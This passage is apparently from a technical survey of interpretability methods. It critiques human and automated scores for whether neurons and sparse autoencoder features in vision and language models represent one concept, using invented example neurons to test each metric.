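Raters may be confident in a description that is wrong. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) therefore used a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. Instead of describing a unit in InceptionV1, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

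The study compared real photographs with the synthetic pictures that researchers had been making to show what a neuron responds to. In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic pictures. Without examples, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who did not. Participants did only slightly better on units the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

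In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this task to test whether bigger networks have more interpretable units. There was some reason to expect this, because in a network with more neurons, fewer of them may have to represent several concepts each. They tested 767 units in nine image models, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed every check on attention and quality.

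People answered correctly about 80% of the time for all the models when the examples were photographs. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped, and two of the newer designs did worse than InceptionV1, the oldest network in the study.

However, a high score on this task is only weak evidence that a unit has one concept rather than two. A participant might see nine random images from C's hundred, then a new cat or car that activates C and an unrelated picture that does not. If any of the nine shows the same kind of thing as the active picture, the participant can choose correctly by matching them. The chance that all nine show the other kind is less than 0.2%, so C would score almost 100%, just like D.

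With only one example image, C's expected score would fall to about 75%, because the example would be of the wrong kind about half the time and the participant would have to guess. D's would stay at 100%. When Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single photograph, accuracy fell to 73%. That drop is not a measure of polysemanticity, because one photograph also leaves it unclear which of its many details matters. Even so, the calculation suggests that a study with nine examples could miss a real change in the number of two-concept neurons. The finding that scale does not help is about how well people can recognise what activates a unit, and it leaves open whether larger models have fewer polysemantic units.

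Accuracy also depends on how extreme the test images are. In the standard version, they are among the images that activate the unit most and least in the dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models with less extreme images, beginning at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell nearly to chance with synthetic pictures. Units that were easy in the standard version did not always stay easy, so people who understand a unit's strongest activations may understand little of its ordinary behaviour.

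Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this was unfair, since the most strongly activating images might form a separate group with its own meaning. They concluded that the test was reasonable because activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But a smooth distribution does not show that the images have the same content. If C responded equally strongly to cats and cars, its activations would still have only one peak.

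Choosing images by percentile also puts units for rare concepts at a disadvantage. A fires on only 10 of the 1,000 images, so it does not fire on an image at its 95th percentile, and participants could only guess. D fires on 100 images and would still be active at the 95th percentile, though not at the 85th. A would fail the harder test before D did just because golden retrievers are less common than dogs. Real units usually have graded activations, so the effect would be less extreme, but a fair test would have to choose images by how strongly they activate the unit as well as by rank.

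In a related experiment, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image affects a unit. The 323 crowd workers and two experts saw two copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and judged which copy activated the unit more. Synthetic pictures helped, but again no more than photographs did. This task is closer to a controlled experiment because the two copies differ only in what is covered. It could show, for example, that a supposed dog neuron was responding to the grass.

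All these studies are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Partly for this reason, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model that compares images.

### Finding the intruder

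Another test asks people to find the item that does not belong. It began in research on topic models, which statistically sort the words in a collection of documents into topics. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) traces the test to a 2009 study by Chang and colleagues, who showed participants several words from one topic and one intruder. The intruder is easy to spot if the topic's words are clearly related, as with "mortgage" among "violin", "flute", "orchestra" and "piano", but hard to spot if they are a jumble. Subramanian and colleagues used the same idea in 2018 on word embeddings in which most of the numbers are zero.

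Paulo and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, adapted the test to SAE features and posted a first version of their study in July 2025. Researchers usually write a description of each feature and score the description. Paulo and Belrose object that a bad score may be due to the description rather than the feature, and that researchers who use this method assume anything meaningful has a short name. They call a feature interpretable if a person can tell inputs that activate it from inputs that don't.

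Each trial shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four passages and some random tokens in the intruder, so the highlighting alone does not reveal the intruder. Paulo and Belrose sort a feature's active inputs into ten equal groups by activation strength, called deciles, and take the four passages in a trial from the same decile, so that the trials cover the whole range of activation. A feature's score is the share of intruders found, averaged over the deciles, and guessing would score 20%.

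The two authors did the human trials themselves, on 105 features from SAEs trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for about one in seven. They did worse on weakly activating passages, though still well above chance, and for the best features their accuracy was more than 75% at every activation strength.

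D would do very well on such a test, because a cat or a bicycle is easy to spot among four dogs. For C, suppose the intruder shows neither a cat nor a car, and the rater always picks a picture unlike all the others, choosing at random if there are two such pictures.

| C's four pictures | How often | Intruder found |
|---|---|---|
| All cats or all cars | 12% | Always |
| Three of one kind, one of the other | 50% | Half the time |
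| Two cats and two cars | 38% | Always |

C's expected score is $0.12 + 0.25 + 0.38 = 0.75$. This is higher than the average for the real features and falls in the second-highest of Paulo and Belrose's five score bands. A neuron with dozens of unrelated meanings would score close to 0.20, so the intruder test is much better at detecting neurons with many unrelated meanings than neurons with only two.

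Sorting by strength can make the test even more lenient. If C fires at strength 10 on cats and 4 on cars, its top five deciles contain only cats and its bottom five only cars. Every trial then has four pictures of the same kind, and C gets a perfect score. The rubric would handle this case better, because its rater has to fit one interpretation to the whole range of strengths.

Paulo and Belrose have a variant that would detect it, in which all five passages activate the feature but one comes from a different activation decile. For a monosemantic feature that is either on or off, accuracy at finding the odd one out should stay near chance, which is 20%. For this version of C, a weakly activating passage about a car would stand out among four strongly activating passages about cats, just as a cat passage would among four car passages.

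Real features showed neither pattern. A language model acting as the rater picked out one passage from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. It picked out one passage from the highest decile among four from the lowest only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. One reading is that many features have a clear central meaning but no sharp boundary, so the strongest passages look alike while the weakest vary too much for any one to stand out.

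A feature also has to score above some threshold to count as interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder test to a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Of 141 features, 61 scored significantly better than the 20% expected by chance. The study set a stricter threshold for interpretability, a score of at least 50%, which guessing would reach for no more than about one feature in a thousand. C would pass even this threshold.

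Language models can also do the rating. On the 105 features that Paulo and Belrose had rated, scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated at 0.83 with the human scores. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated at 0.52 with the human ones. The models mostly gave features lower scores than people did, which is mildly reassuring because a model that detected patterns people can't see would have given higher scores. In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose an odd-one-out test for images and biological data in which a model of perceived similarity makes the choice. The test uses only the inputs that activate a unit most, so it would misclassify the uneven version of C as a cat neuron.

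### Agreement between raters

A rating means little if another person would have given a different one. Paulo and Belrose found that two people's intruder scores on 40 features correlated at 0.87, though each feature had only three to five trials. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's scores and 0.69 with the other's.

Open-ended judgements seem to vary more. The six people who looked for patterns in BERT's sentences found from about 0.6 to 1.6 per set. Language models' judgements vary too. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models rated the coherence of 75 features from each feature's top 15 passages, without knowing which SAE the feature came from, and their scores had a correlation of 0.74. People and models can also agree more closely on single answers than on overall scores. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators predicted when features would be active and matched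 a language model's predictions 97.3% of the time, but the resulting scores again had a correlation of 0.74.

Raters can also agree and still be wrong. Two people who see only the strongest images for the uneven version of C will both call it a cat neuron. Something similar happened in the BERT study, where the two annotators agreed on whether there was a pattern in 92% of the sets for neurons and only 62% of the random sets, but the patterns they agreed on changed from one dataset to the next. Showing people inputs from several datasets and from the whole range of activation would do more to prevent such mistakes than adding raters.

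### Whether raters have judged how general a unit is

None of these studies, and apparently no other human study, asked raters whether a unit stands for "animal", "dog" or "golden retriever". Bricken and colleagues came close by asking about specificity, but they added the answer to the total score, so broad units lost points. Marks and colleagues had raters score a feature's "semantic complexity" from 0 to 100, but complexity is not the same as generality.

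The nearest precedent, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), predates SAEs for language models. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues showed crowd workers the image regions that most activated each unit in two image networks and asked them to name the common theme. The workers also sorted the themes into six levels: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. Among units whose images mostly fitted the theme, those in later layers tended to have higher-level themes.

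These levels describe the kind of thing a unit detects, not how broadly it applies. A and D would both be at the level of objects. The standard intruder test cannot tell them apart either, because a bicycle is as easy to spot among four golden retrievers as among four dogs of different breeds. A poodle would be a better intruder for this purpose, because it is valid for A, which does not respond to poodles, but not for D, which does. But Paulo and Belrose take their intruders from inputs that activate any other feature, so the intruders will seldom be closely related to the feature being tested.

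## Scores from concept labels and from the similarity of inputs

Automated scores avoid the expense of human ratings, so researchers can apply them to millions of units. Some compare a unit's activations with labels people have attached to the data, so researchers can choose how broad or specific the concepts are by their choice of labels. Others need no labels and use a second model to measure the similarity between inputs that activate a unit.

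### Overlap with a labelled concept

Precision is the share of a unit's firings that fall on examples of a concept. Recall is the share of the concept's examples on which the unit fires. Intersection over union, or IoU, combines the two. If $F$ is the set of inputs on which the unit fires and $L$ is the set of inputs with the label, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap L|}{|F \cup L|}$$

IoU is 1 only if the two sets are identical. The four invented neurons score as follows.

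| Neuron | "Dog": precision | "Dog": recall | "Dog": IoU | "Golden retriever": precision | "Golden retriever": recall | "Golden retriever": IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Changing the label reverses the IoU scores of A and D, although neither neuron has changed. Precision and recall show whether a neuron is too narrow or too broad for its label. A is too narrow for "dog", so its recall is low, and D is too broad for "golden retriever", so its precision is low.

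C has to be scored against other labels. For "cat", 50 images are in both sets and 150 are in at least one, so C's IoU is 0.33, and the same holds for "car". Now suppose the only labels are "dog", "cat" and "car". A's best IoU is then 0.1, because no label matches the single breed it responds to. A ranking by best IoU would therefore put C, which responds to two unrelated concepts, above A.

Real activations are graded, so researchers also have to choose a threshold above which a unit counts as firing. The uneven version of C, which fires at strength 10 on cats and 4 on cars, has a precision of 0.5 for "cat" if any activation counts, and 1 if the threshold is 5.

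Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, describe how Network Dissection, a 2017 method, applies the idea to parts of images. It compares the places in a picture where a unit is active with outlines of objects, parts and materials, and gives the unit the label that fits best. Gupta and Kumar object that the method was not designed for units that fit several concepts. Also listing the second-best label would identify C as polysemantic, since it fits "cat" and "car" equally. But D also has a second label, "golden retriever", so a second label is a sign of polysemanticity only if neither concept includes the other.

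### The Feature Monosemanticity Score

IoU scores each unit separately. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, also consider the rest of the dictionary, because a concept may be spread over many features. To compute their Feature Monosemanticity Score, they take texts labelled as having or lacking a concept, such as toxicity, and train a decision tree to predict the label from the feature activations. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The first test uses the most informative feature, and $a_0$ is the accuracy of that test alone.

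Next they remove that feature and train a new tree. If the accuracy of its first question, $a_1$, is still high, another feature carries much the same information. Finally they restore the full set and let the tree use more and more features, recording the accuracies $c_1, \dots, c_n$ until the predictions are nearly perfect. The three results combine as follows:

$$\mathrm{local} = 2\,(a_0 - a_1), \qquad \mathrm{global} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0)$$

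$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{local} + \mathrm{global}}{2}$$

A perfect score requires one feature that predicts the concept without error, and predictions no better than chance once that feature is removed. In the paper's worked example, an existing SAE for the language model Llama 3 had $a_0 = 0.75$, a local score of 0.10 and a global score of 0.79. Multiplying $a_0$ by the mean of the local and global scores gives $0.75 \times 0.445 \approx 0.33$. The figure in the paper is 0.34, presumably because of rounding.

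In the main experiment, Härle and colleagues compared an ordinary SAE with a guided one, whose training used the concept labels and reserved one feature for each concept. The 26 concepts were toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers. The table gives averages over the three groups.

| | Accuracy of best feature | Local | Global | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
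| Ordinary SAE | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Guided SAE | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Removing the ordinary SAE's best feature had little effect, and the ordinary SAE needed 41 features on average to match the accuracy of a single guided one. The researchers conclude that ordinary SAEs spread concepts over many features. However, both SAEs kept 2,048 of their 24,576 features active at once, many times more than the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, so there was little pressure to concentrate a concept in one feature. The guided SAE also had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of label that the score uses. The main experiments did not score the model's own neurons, so they do not show whether SAE features are better than neurons.

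The figure of 0.27 is also hard to interpret. The formula gives features that carry no information about a concept a score of 0.25, because accuracy starts at 0.5 and adding features never improves it. Suppose instead that the 100 dogs belong to ten breeds of ten dogs each, and that a dictionary has one unit for each breed that detects it perfectly. In a sample with equal numbers of dogs and other images, the best unit predicts "dog" with an accuracy of 0.55, removing it doesn't change the accuracy, and each further unit adds 0.05. The final score is about 0.21, which is lower than the score for features with no information.

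A neuron can also score poorly because another neuron carries similar information. In a layer consisting of A, B, C and D, D predicts "dog" perfectly, but without D the tree can use B, whose accuracy is 0.95. D's local score is therefore 0.10, and its final score is 0.55. By contrast, a neuron that fires on all 100 cats and all 100 cars, in a layer with no other information about cats, has an accuracy of 0.94 as a cat detector and a final score of 0.89. The formula mostly measures whether a concept has only one feature, which Zhang and Wang call non-redundancy, and gives much less weight to whether that feature represents only one concept.

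### Separating the activations for different concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with the original model in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each concept in a dataset, they first listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. For four parts of speech, the lists for the language model Gemma 2 2B shared about 38% of their units, while those for an SAE with 16,000 features shared about 18%.

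They considered this comparison too coarse, because a unit may respond to two concepts in clearly different ways. Their separability score therefore uses the whole distribution of a unit's activations. Let $p_i$ be the distribution for inputs with label $i$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is a normalised form of the Jensen–Shannon distance:

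$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the activations look the same for every concept and 1 if no two concepts produce the same activation. A separate rule gives a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept. For Gemma 2 2B, SAEs had the better average score across units on all five datasets.

| Dataset | Original model | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
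|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The special rule may account for part of this gain. With "dog", "cat" and "car" as the labels, the formula alone gives D a score of 0.76 and A only 0.19, because A doesn't fire on most dogs. The rule raises both to 1, while C stays at 0.40. That seems reasonable for A, but a feature that fired on only one sentence would also score 1. Such features are more likely in a sparse dictionary than among the original model's units, which are active on nearly everything.

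The formula also measures how well a neuron's responses are separated, so a neuron can score highly while responding to more than one concept. A neuron that fires at strength 10 on every cat, at 4 on every car and never on a dog would score 1, because the three distributions do not overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a unit with well-separated responses may still count as monosemantic. Later layers could perhaps use the difference in strength to tell cats from cars, but by most definitions the neuron has two concepts.

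The baseline also has a problem. The "neurons" of the original model are the individual numbers in a layer's hidden state, like the 768 numbers in the study of BERT, so there may have been little reason to expect them to correspond to concepts.

### Average similarity between inputs

Researchers don't need labels if they only want to know whether a unit's inputs belong together. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, called an embedding, and similar pictures should get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

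Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an early score of this type, the average similarity among the five images that most activate a unit. They checked their similarity measure by using it to predict human participants' choices in a forced-choice test. The predictions were fairly accurate for the early layers of one network but not for the later ones, where concepts are more abstract, so they limited the rest of their analysis to an early layer.

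Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, use a stronger encoder, DINOv2, and all the images in a large collection. They first rescale a unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation on image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, their MonoSemanticity Score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit:

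$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

(The paper prints the divisor as the number of pairs. With that divisor, a unit active on 1% of images could not score above 0.0001, whereas the paper reports scores of up to 1.00, so the divisor must be the total weight.)

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between two pictures of the same kind of thing and 0.2 otherwise. D scores 0.8, because all its images are dogs. C has 2,450 pairs of the same kind and 2,500 mixed pairs, so its score is

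$$\frac{2450 \times 0.8 + 2500 \times 0.2}{4950} \approx 0.50$$

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 top-activating images of one unit beside those of another and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, from a pool of 71, and the majority decided. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The paper's appendix gives 100% for that widest gap, which had only 63 questions.)

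This is good evidence that the score tracks how similar a set of images looks to people, but weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because people were asked only about similarity. They might judge the images for a "red sports cars" neuron more similar than those for a "musical instruments" neuron, even if both neurons stood for exactly one concept. They also saw only the top 16 images, whereas the score depends on the whole collection.

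In the last layer of the image model CLIP, the original neurons had an average score of 0.0135. The features of SAEs with four times as many units averaged 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the design. But the original neurons' scores are suspiciously uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 and best and worst scores that both round to 0.01.

The rescaling is a likely explanation. Suppose D's activation is 10 on dogs, about 0 on nearly everything else, and −10 on one unusual image. After rescaling, dogs get a weight of 1 and nearly all other images get 0.5. Pairs of dogs make up only about 3% of the total weight, so D's score is close to the average similarity of any two images, however selective D is. SAE features avoid this because they are exactly 0 on most images. The comparison is therefore biased against units whose activations can be negative, and much of the gap may be unrelated to how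 many concepts each unit has.

### A machine in the place of human participants

The Machine Interpretability Score of Zimmermann and colleagues imitates the forced-choice experiments more closely. A model called DreamSim, which its makers tuned to match human judgements of similarity, compares two new images with a set $E^+$ that strongly activates the unit and a set $E^-$ that does not. For each new image $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to $E^+$ minus its average similarity to $E^-$. If $q^+$ is the image that activates the unit and $q^-$ is the other, the probability of a correct choice is

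$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The only free parameter is $\alpha$, which sets how confident the simulated participant is. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a value of 0.16 using 5% of the units that people had already rated. (Their formula multiplies by $\alpha$, but then no score could exceed 0.66, and they report averages of 0.99.)

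The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Human accuracy is noisy because only about 30 people judged each unit, so even a perfect predictor would reach an estimated 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98. In the 2023 study that collected the human data, Zimmermann and colleagues had tested simpler substitutes and found no meaningful relation between people's accuracy on a unit and how rarely the unit fires, or how concentrated its activation is within an image.

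They also tested predictions about new units. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to take the usual test. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones. A score that merely fitted the earlier data would probably not have predicted these results.

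A score that closely imitates the human test also shares its weaknesses. With the similarities used above, a new dog has a similarity of 0.8 to D's examples and 0.2 to unrelated pictures, so $p$ is about 0.98. A new cat has an average similarity of 0.5 to C's mixture of cats and cars, so $p$ is about 0.87. C is penalized more than it was with human participants, who barely marked it down, but its score is still higher than the roughly 80% that people averaged on real units.

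The lower cost made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Models that classify images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used a different similarity score and found nearly the opposite. Among common pretrained image models, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually had less interpretable units. This study covered far fewer models and only the second-to-last layer, which may explain why the results differ even though both scores agree well with people's judgments.

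### One loose concept or two tight ones

Average similarity can be low because a neuron responds to two unrelated things, or because it responds to one concept whose examples look very different. Dreyer and colleagues therefore use two measures. They collect the images that most activate a unit and crop each one to the part that matters for the activation. One measure, clarity, is the average similarity over all pairs of the cropped images. They acknowledge that clarity will be low for abstract concepts.

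For polysemanticity, a clustering algorithm splits the images into two groups. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the sums of the embeddings in each group, then

$$\mathrm{polysemanticity} = 1 - \cos(V_1, V_2)$$

A hypothetical neuron for striped patterns might have top images of zebras, flags and fish, where every pair of images has a similarity of 0.3. The table uses 20 top images per neuron, and ten of neuron C's show cats and ten show cars.

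| Neuron | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Stripes | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Clarity ranks the stripes neuron below C, but the polysemanticity measure ranks them correctly. This is because any two groups of striped things are about as similar on average as any other two, whereas C's cats and cars form separate groups.

In user studies with more than 218 participants, Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgements. To judge polysemanticity, participants looked at 20 images and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The new measure predicted their answers better than clarity did.

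The studies excluded participants who did badly on control questions, which left 85 of 108 sets of answers in the polysemanticity study. The control images came from units with the highest computed clarity, shown either alone or mixed with images from another such unit. Participants whose answers differed from the encoder's scores for those units were therefore more likely to be excluded, which could have raised the correlation somewhat. The encoder may sometimes be more accurate than people. Given three sets of images, two of them from the same neuron, participants picked the odd one out 85.6% of the time, while the embeddings identified it more than 97% of the time.

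### The Polysemanticity Index

Clustering algorithms will split any set of images into groups, so a score based on clusters needs a comparison with chance. Gupta and Kumar build such a comparison into their Polysemanticity Index. For each unit, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, embed them with CLIP and divide them into two to five clusters. They then measure three things:

- how well separated the clusters are ($S$);
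- how closely the clusters correspond to the dataset's class labels ($Q$);
- how clearly each cluster matches one written phrase better than the next best, from a list of 1,602 ($D$).

They repeat each measurement on randomised data and compute how many standard deviations the real result lies above the random average. The function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a result at chance. The index is the product of the three values, so a unit needs strong evidence of all three kinds to score high. A unit at chance on all three measurements has an index of $0.5^3 = 0.125$.

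The index separated real units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, from randomised ones almost perfectly, and it was higher in the last block of layers than in the block before it. Gupta and Kumar infer that polysemanticity grows with depth. Another explanation is that later layers respond to things like dog faces and car wheels, which have names and class labels, while earlier layers respond to textures, which often have neither. Two of the index's three factors are higher for clusters that are easy to name, so a neuron that responds to two unrelated textures could get a low score.

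The first factor's comparison with chance is flawed. Gupta and Kumar randomise the embeddings by rotating them all together, which leaves the distance between every pair unchanged. The rotated images have exactly the same clusters as before, so they cannot show how much clustering would arise by chance. The second factor's comparison is sound, because shuffling the cluster assignments breaks any connection with the labels. But this factor depends on how specific the labels are. If D's top images formed clusters by breed and the labels were breeds, $Q$ would be high, and a good dog neuron would seem more polysemantic.

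The rankings are not very stable either. Rankings from 40 patches per unit correlated at only 0.42 with rankings from 50. Changing the text encoder gave values of $D$ that correlated at only 0.21 with the originals. Gupta and Kumar take this as a sign that distinctness depends on which language model is used to measure it.

### What the top inputs leave out

Most of these scores use only the inputs that activate a unit most, so they can miss a second concept that activates it less. The uneven version of C, with strength 10 on cats and 4 on cars, has only cats among its top 20 images. Its average similarity is 0.8, the same as D's, and the polysemanticity measure of Dreyer and colleagues falls to 0.02. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their index has the same limitation.

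The MonoSemanticity Score does better because it includes every image. For this neuron, a pair of cats has weight 1, a cat paired with a car has weight 0.4, and a pair of cars has weight 0.16. The score is about 0.55, well below D's 0.8.

Including every input does not help if the second concept is rare. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) found a neuron in the language model GPT-2 with one common behaviour and one rare one. Among the examples that strongly activated it, those showing the common behaviour outnumbered the others by almost 50 to 1, so anyone reading a few dozen would probably have called the neuron monosemantic. A rare behaviour also has little effect on an average. A neuron that fires equally strongly on 98 cats and 2 cars would have a MonoSemanticity Score of 0.78, barely lower than if it fired on cats alone.

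Foote's remedy is to collect many examples and cluster them. For each neuron, Foote collected up to 100 examples with at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, taking the first ones found rather than the strongest to include more varied behaviour. One neuron's examples fell into six clusters, two of which were about numbers of events. Counting clusters can reveal a concept that accounts for 2% of the examples, but researchers must decide how different two clusters have to be to count as separate concepts.

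### Dependence on the embedding

The scores also depend on the encoder that supplies the embeddings. In some encoders, all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated pictures appear similar. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between two images was 0.52 for the encoder CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. The same SAE features also had their highest MonoSemanticity Scores with CLIP and their lowest with DINOv3.

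When Pach and colleagues used CLIP instead of DINOv2 as the encoder, the average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for the original neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for the better SAE. A score of 0.48 would therefore be high with DINOv2 but no better than the original neurons' average with CLIP. One partial correction is to treat the original neurons' average as the score for unrelated images and measure how far the SAE's features get from there toward 1. By that calculation, the features get 22% of the way with DINOv2 and 27% with CLIP, so the two encoders roughly agree.

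Filus and Pokuciński avoid using an outside encoder. They describe each image by the set of SAE features active on it, and define the similarity of two images as the IoU of their sets. A feature's score is the average similarity between the images that activate it. For 16 of 18 SAEs trained on DINOv3, this score's correlation with the MonoSemanticity Score was above 0.75. Agreement varied more for CLIP, which they attribute to the encoder.

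Their score relies on the assumption that pictures with one concept in common will have others in common too, as wings go with beaks and feathers. That may be true of birds but not of colours. A feature for "red" might fire on a picture whose active features are "red", "car" and "road", and on another with "red", "flower" and "garden". The pictures share one feature out of five, so their similarity is 0.2. If C were a feature in the same dictionary, it might fire on a picture with "fur" and "whiskers" and on another with "wheel" and "road". These pictures would share only C, so their similarity would also be 0.2.

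Foote avoids outside encoders with a different method that also works for text. For each input, Foote lists the products of values and weights that the neuron adds up, then compares two inputs by the cosine between their lists. For a neuron with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ and no bias, the inputs $(5, 0, 3)$ and $(0, 5, 3)$ both produce an activation of 5. Their lists are $(5, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 5, 0)$, whose cosine is 0, so the two inputs activate the neuron for entirely different reasons. Across GPT-2's neurons, clusters based on these lists were tighter and further apart than clusters based on the inputs alone.

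A neuron can activate for different reasons on inputs that show the same concept. For example, Foote's method could divide the inputs of the dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 into left-facing and right-facing heads, although Olah and colleagues count both as one concept.

### The advantage of narrow concepts

Any score based on average similarity will be higher for narrow concepts whose examples look alike. Suppose two golden retrievers have a similarity of 0.9, two dogs 0.8, a dog and a cat 0.4, and a cat and a car 0.2. Neuron A scores 0.9 and neuron D about 0.8. A neuron for "animal" that fired on every dog and every cat would score only 0.60, slightly more than neuron C's 0.50. If the encoder placed dogs and cats as far apart as cats and cars, the "animal" neuron and C would have the same score, and no threshold could separate broad concepts from unrelated mixtures.

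Pach and colleagues observed this pattern in a nested SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals. The first few units of a nested SAE learn to reconstruct the activations as well as they can without the rest, which should push them toward broad concepts. The first three units averaged a score of 0.06, and the last and largest group averaged 0.24. Pach and colleagues interpret this to mean that the last group contains the most specialised units. That is reasonable, but the first units' low scores do not show that they are polysemantic, because a unit for all plants would also activate on very varied images.

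Narrow units tend to score higher, which can also distort comparisons between dictionaries. In SAEs that differed only in how many units could be active per image, the average score was 0.37 with a limit of one and 0.07 with a limit of 50. The SAE with the higher score explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% for the other. The best units in the widest SAEs scored 1.00, which requires images with practically identical embeddings. A unit that fired only on two copies of the same photograph would also score 1.00.

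## Scores from written descriptions of a unit

A similarity score can show that a unit's inputs belong together, but not what they have in common. Other automated scores start with a language model's description of the common theme. The unit scores well if a reader can use the description to predict when the unit will be active on new inputs. This has become the standard automated test for features of language models. Its weakness is that a low score could be due to a poor description rather than the unit.

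### From examples to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the procedure in three steps. They run a model on ten million tokens of text and record when each SAE feature is active. For each feature, they show a second language model, the describer, 40 short passages that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a brief description. Finally, a language model acting as judge uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on passages the describer did not see. They estimate that describing a million features costs about $200.

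Scoring rules differ in what the judge has to predict. The oldest rule, simulation, comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. As Zhang and Wang recount it, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL, each from five top-activating passages. Given only the description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of other passages, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat{a}$ and the real ones $a$:

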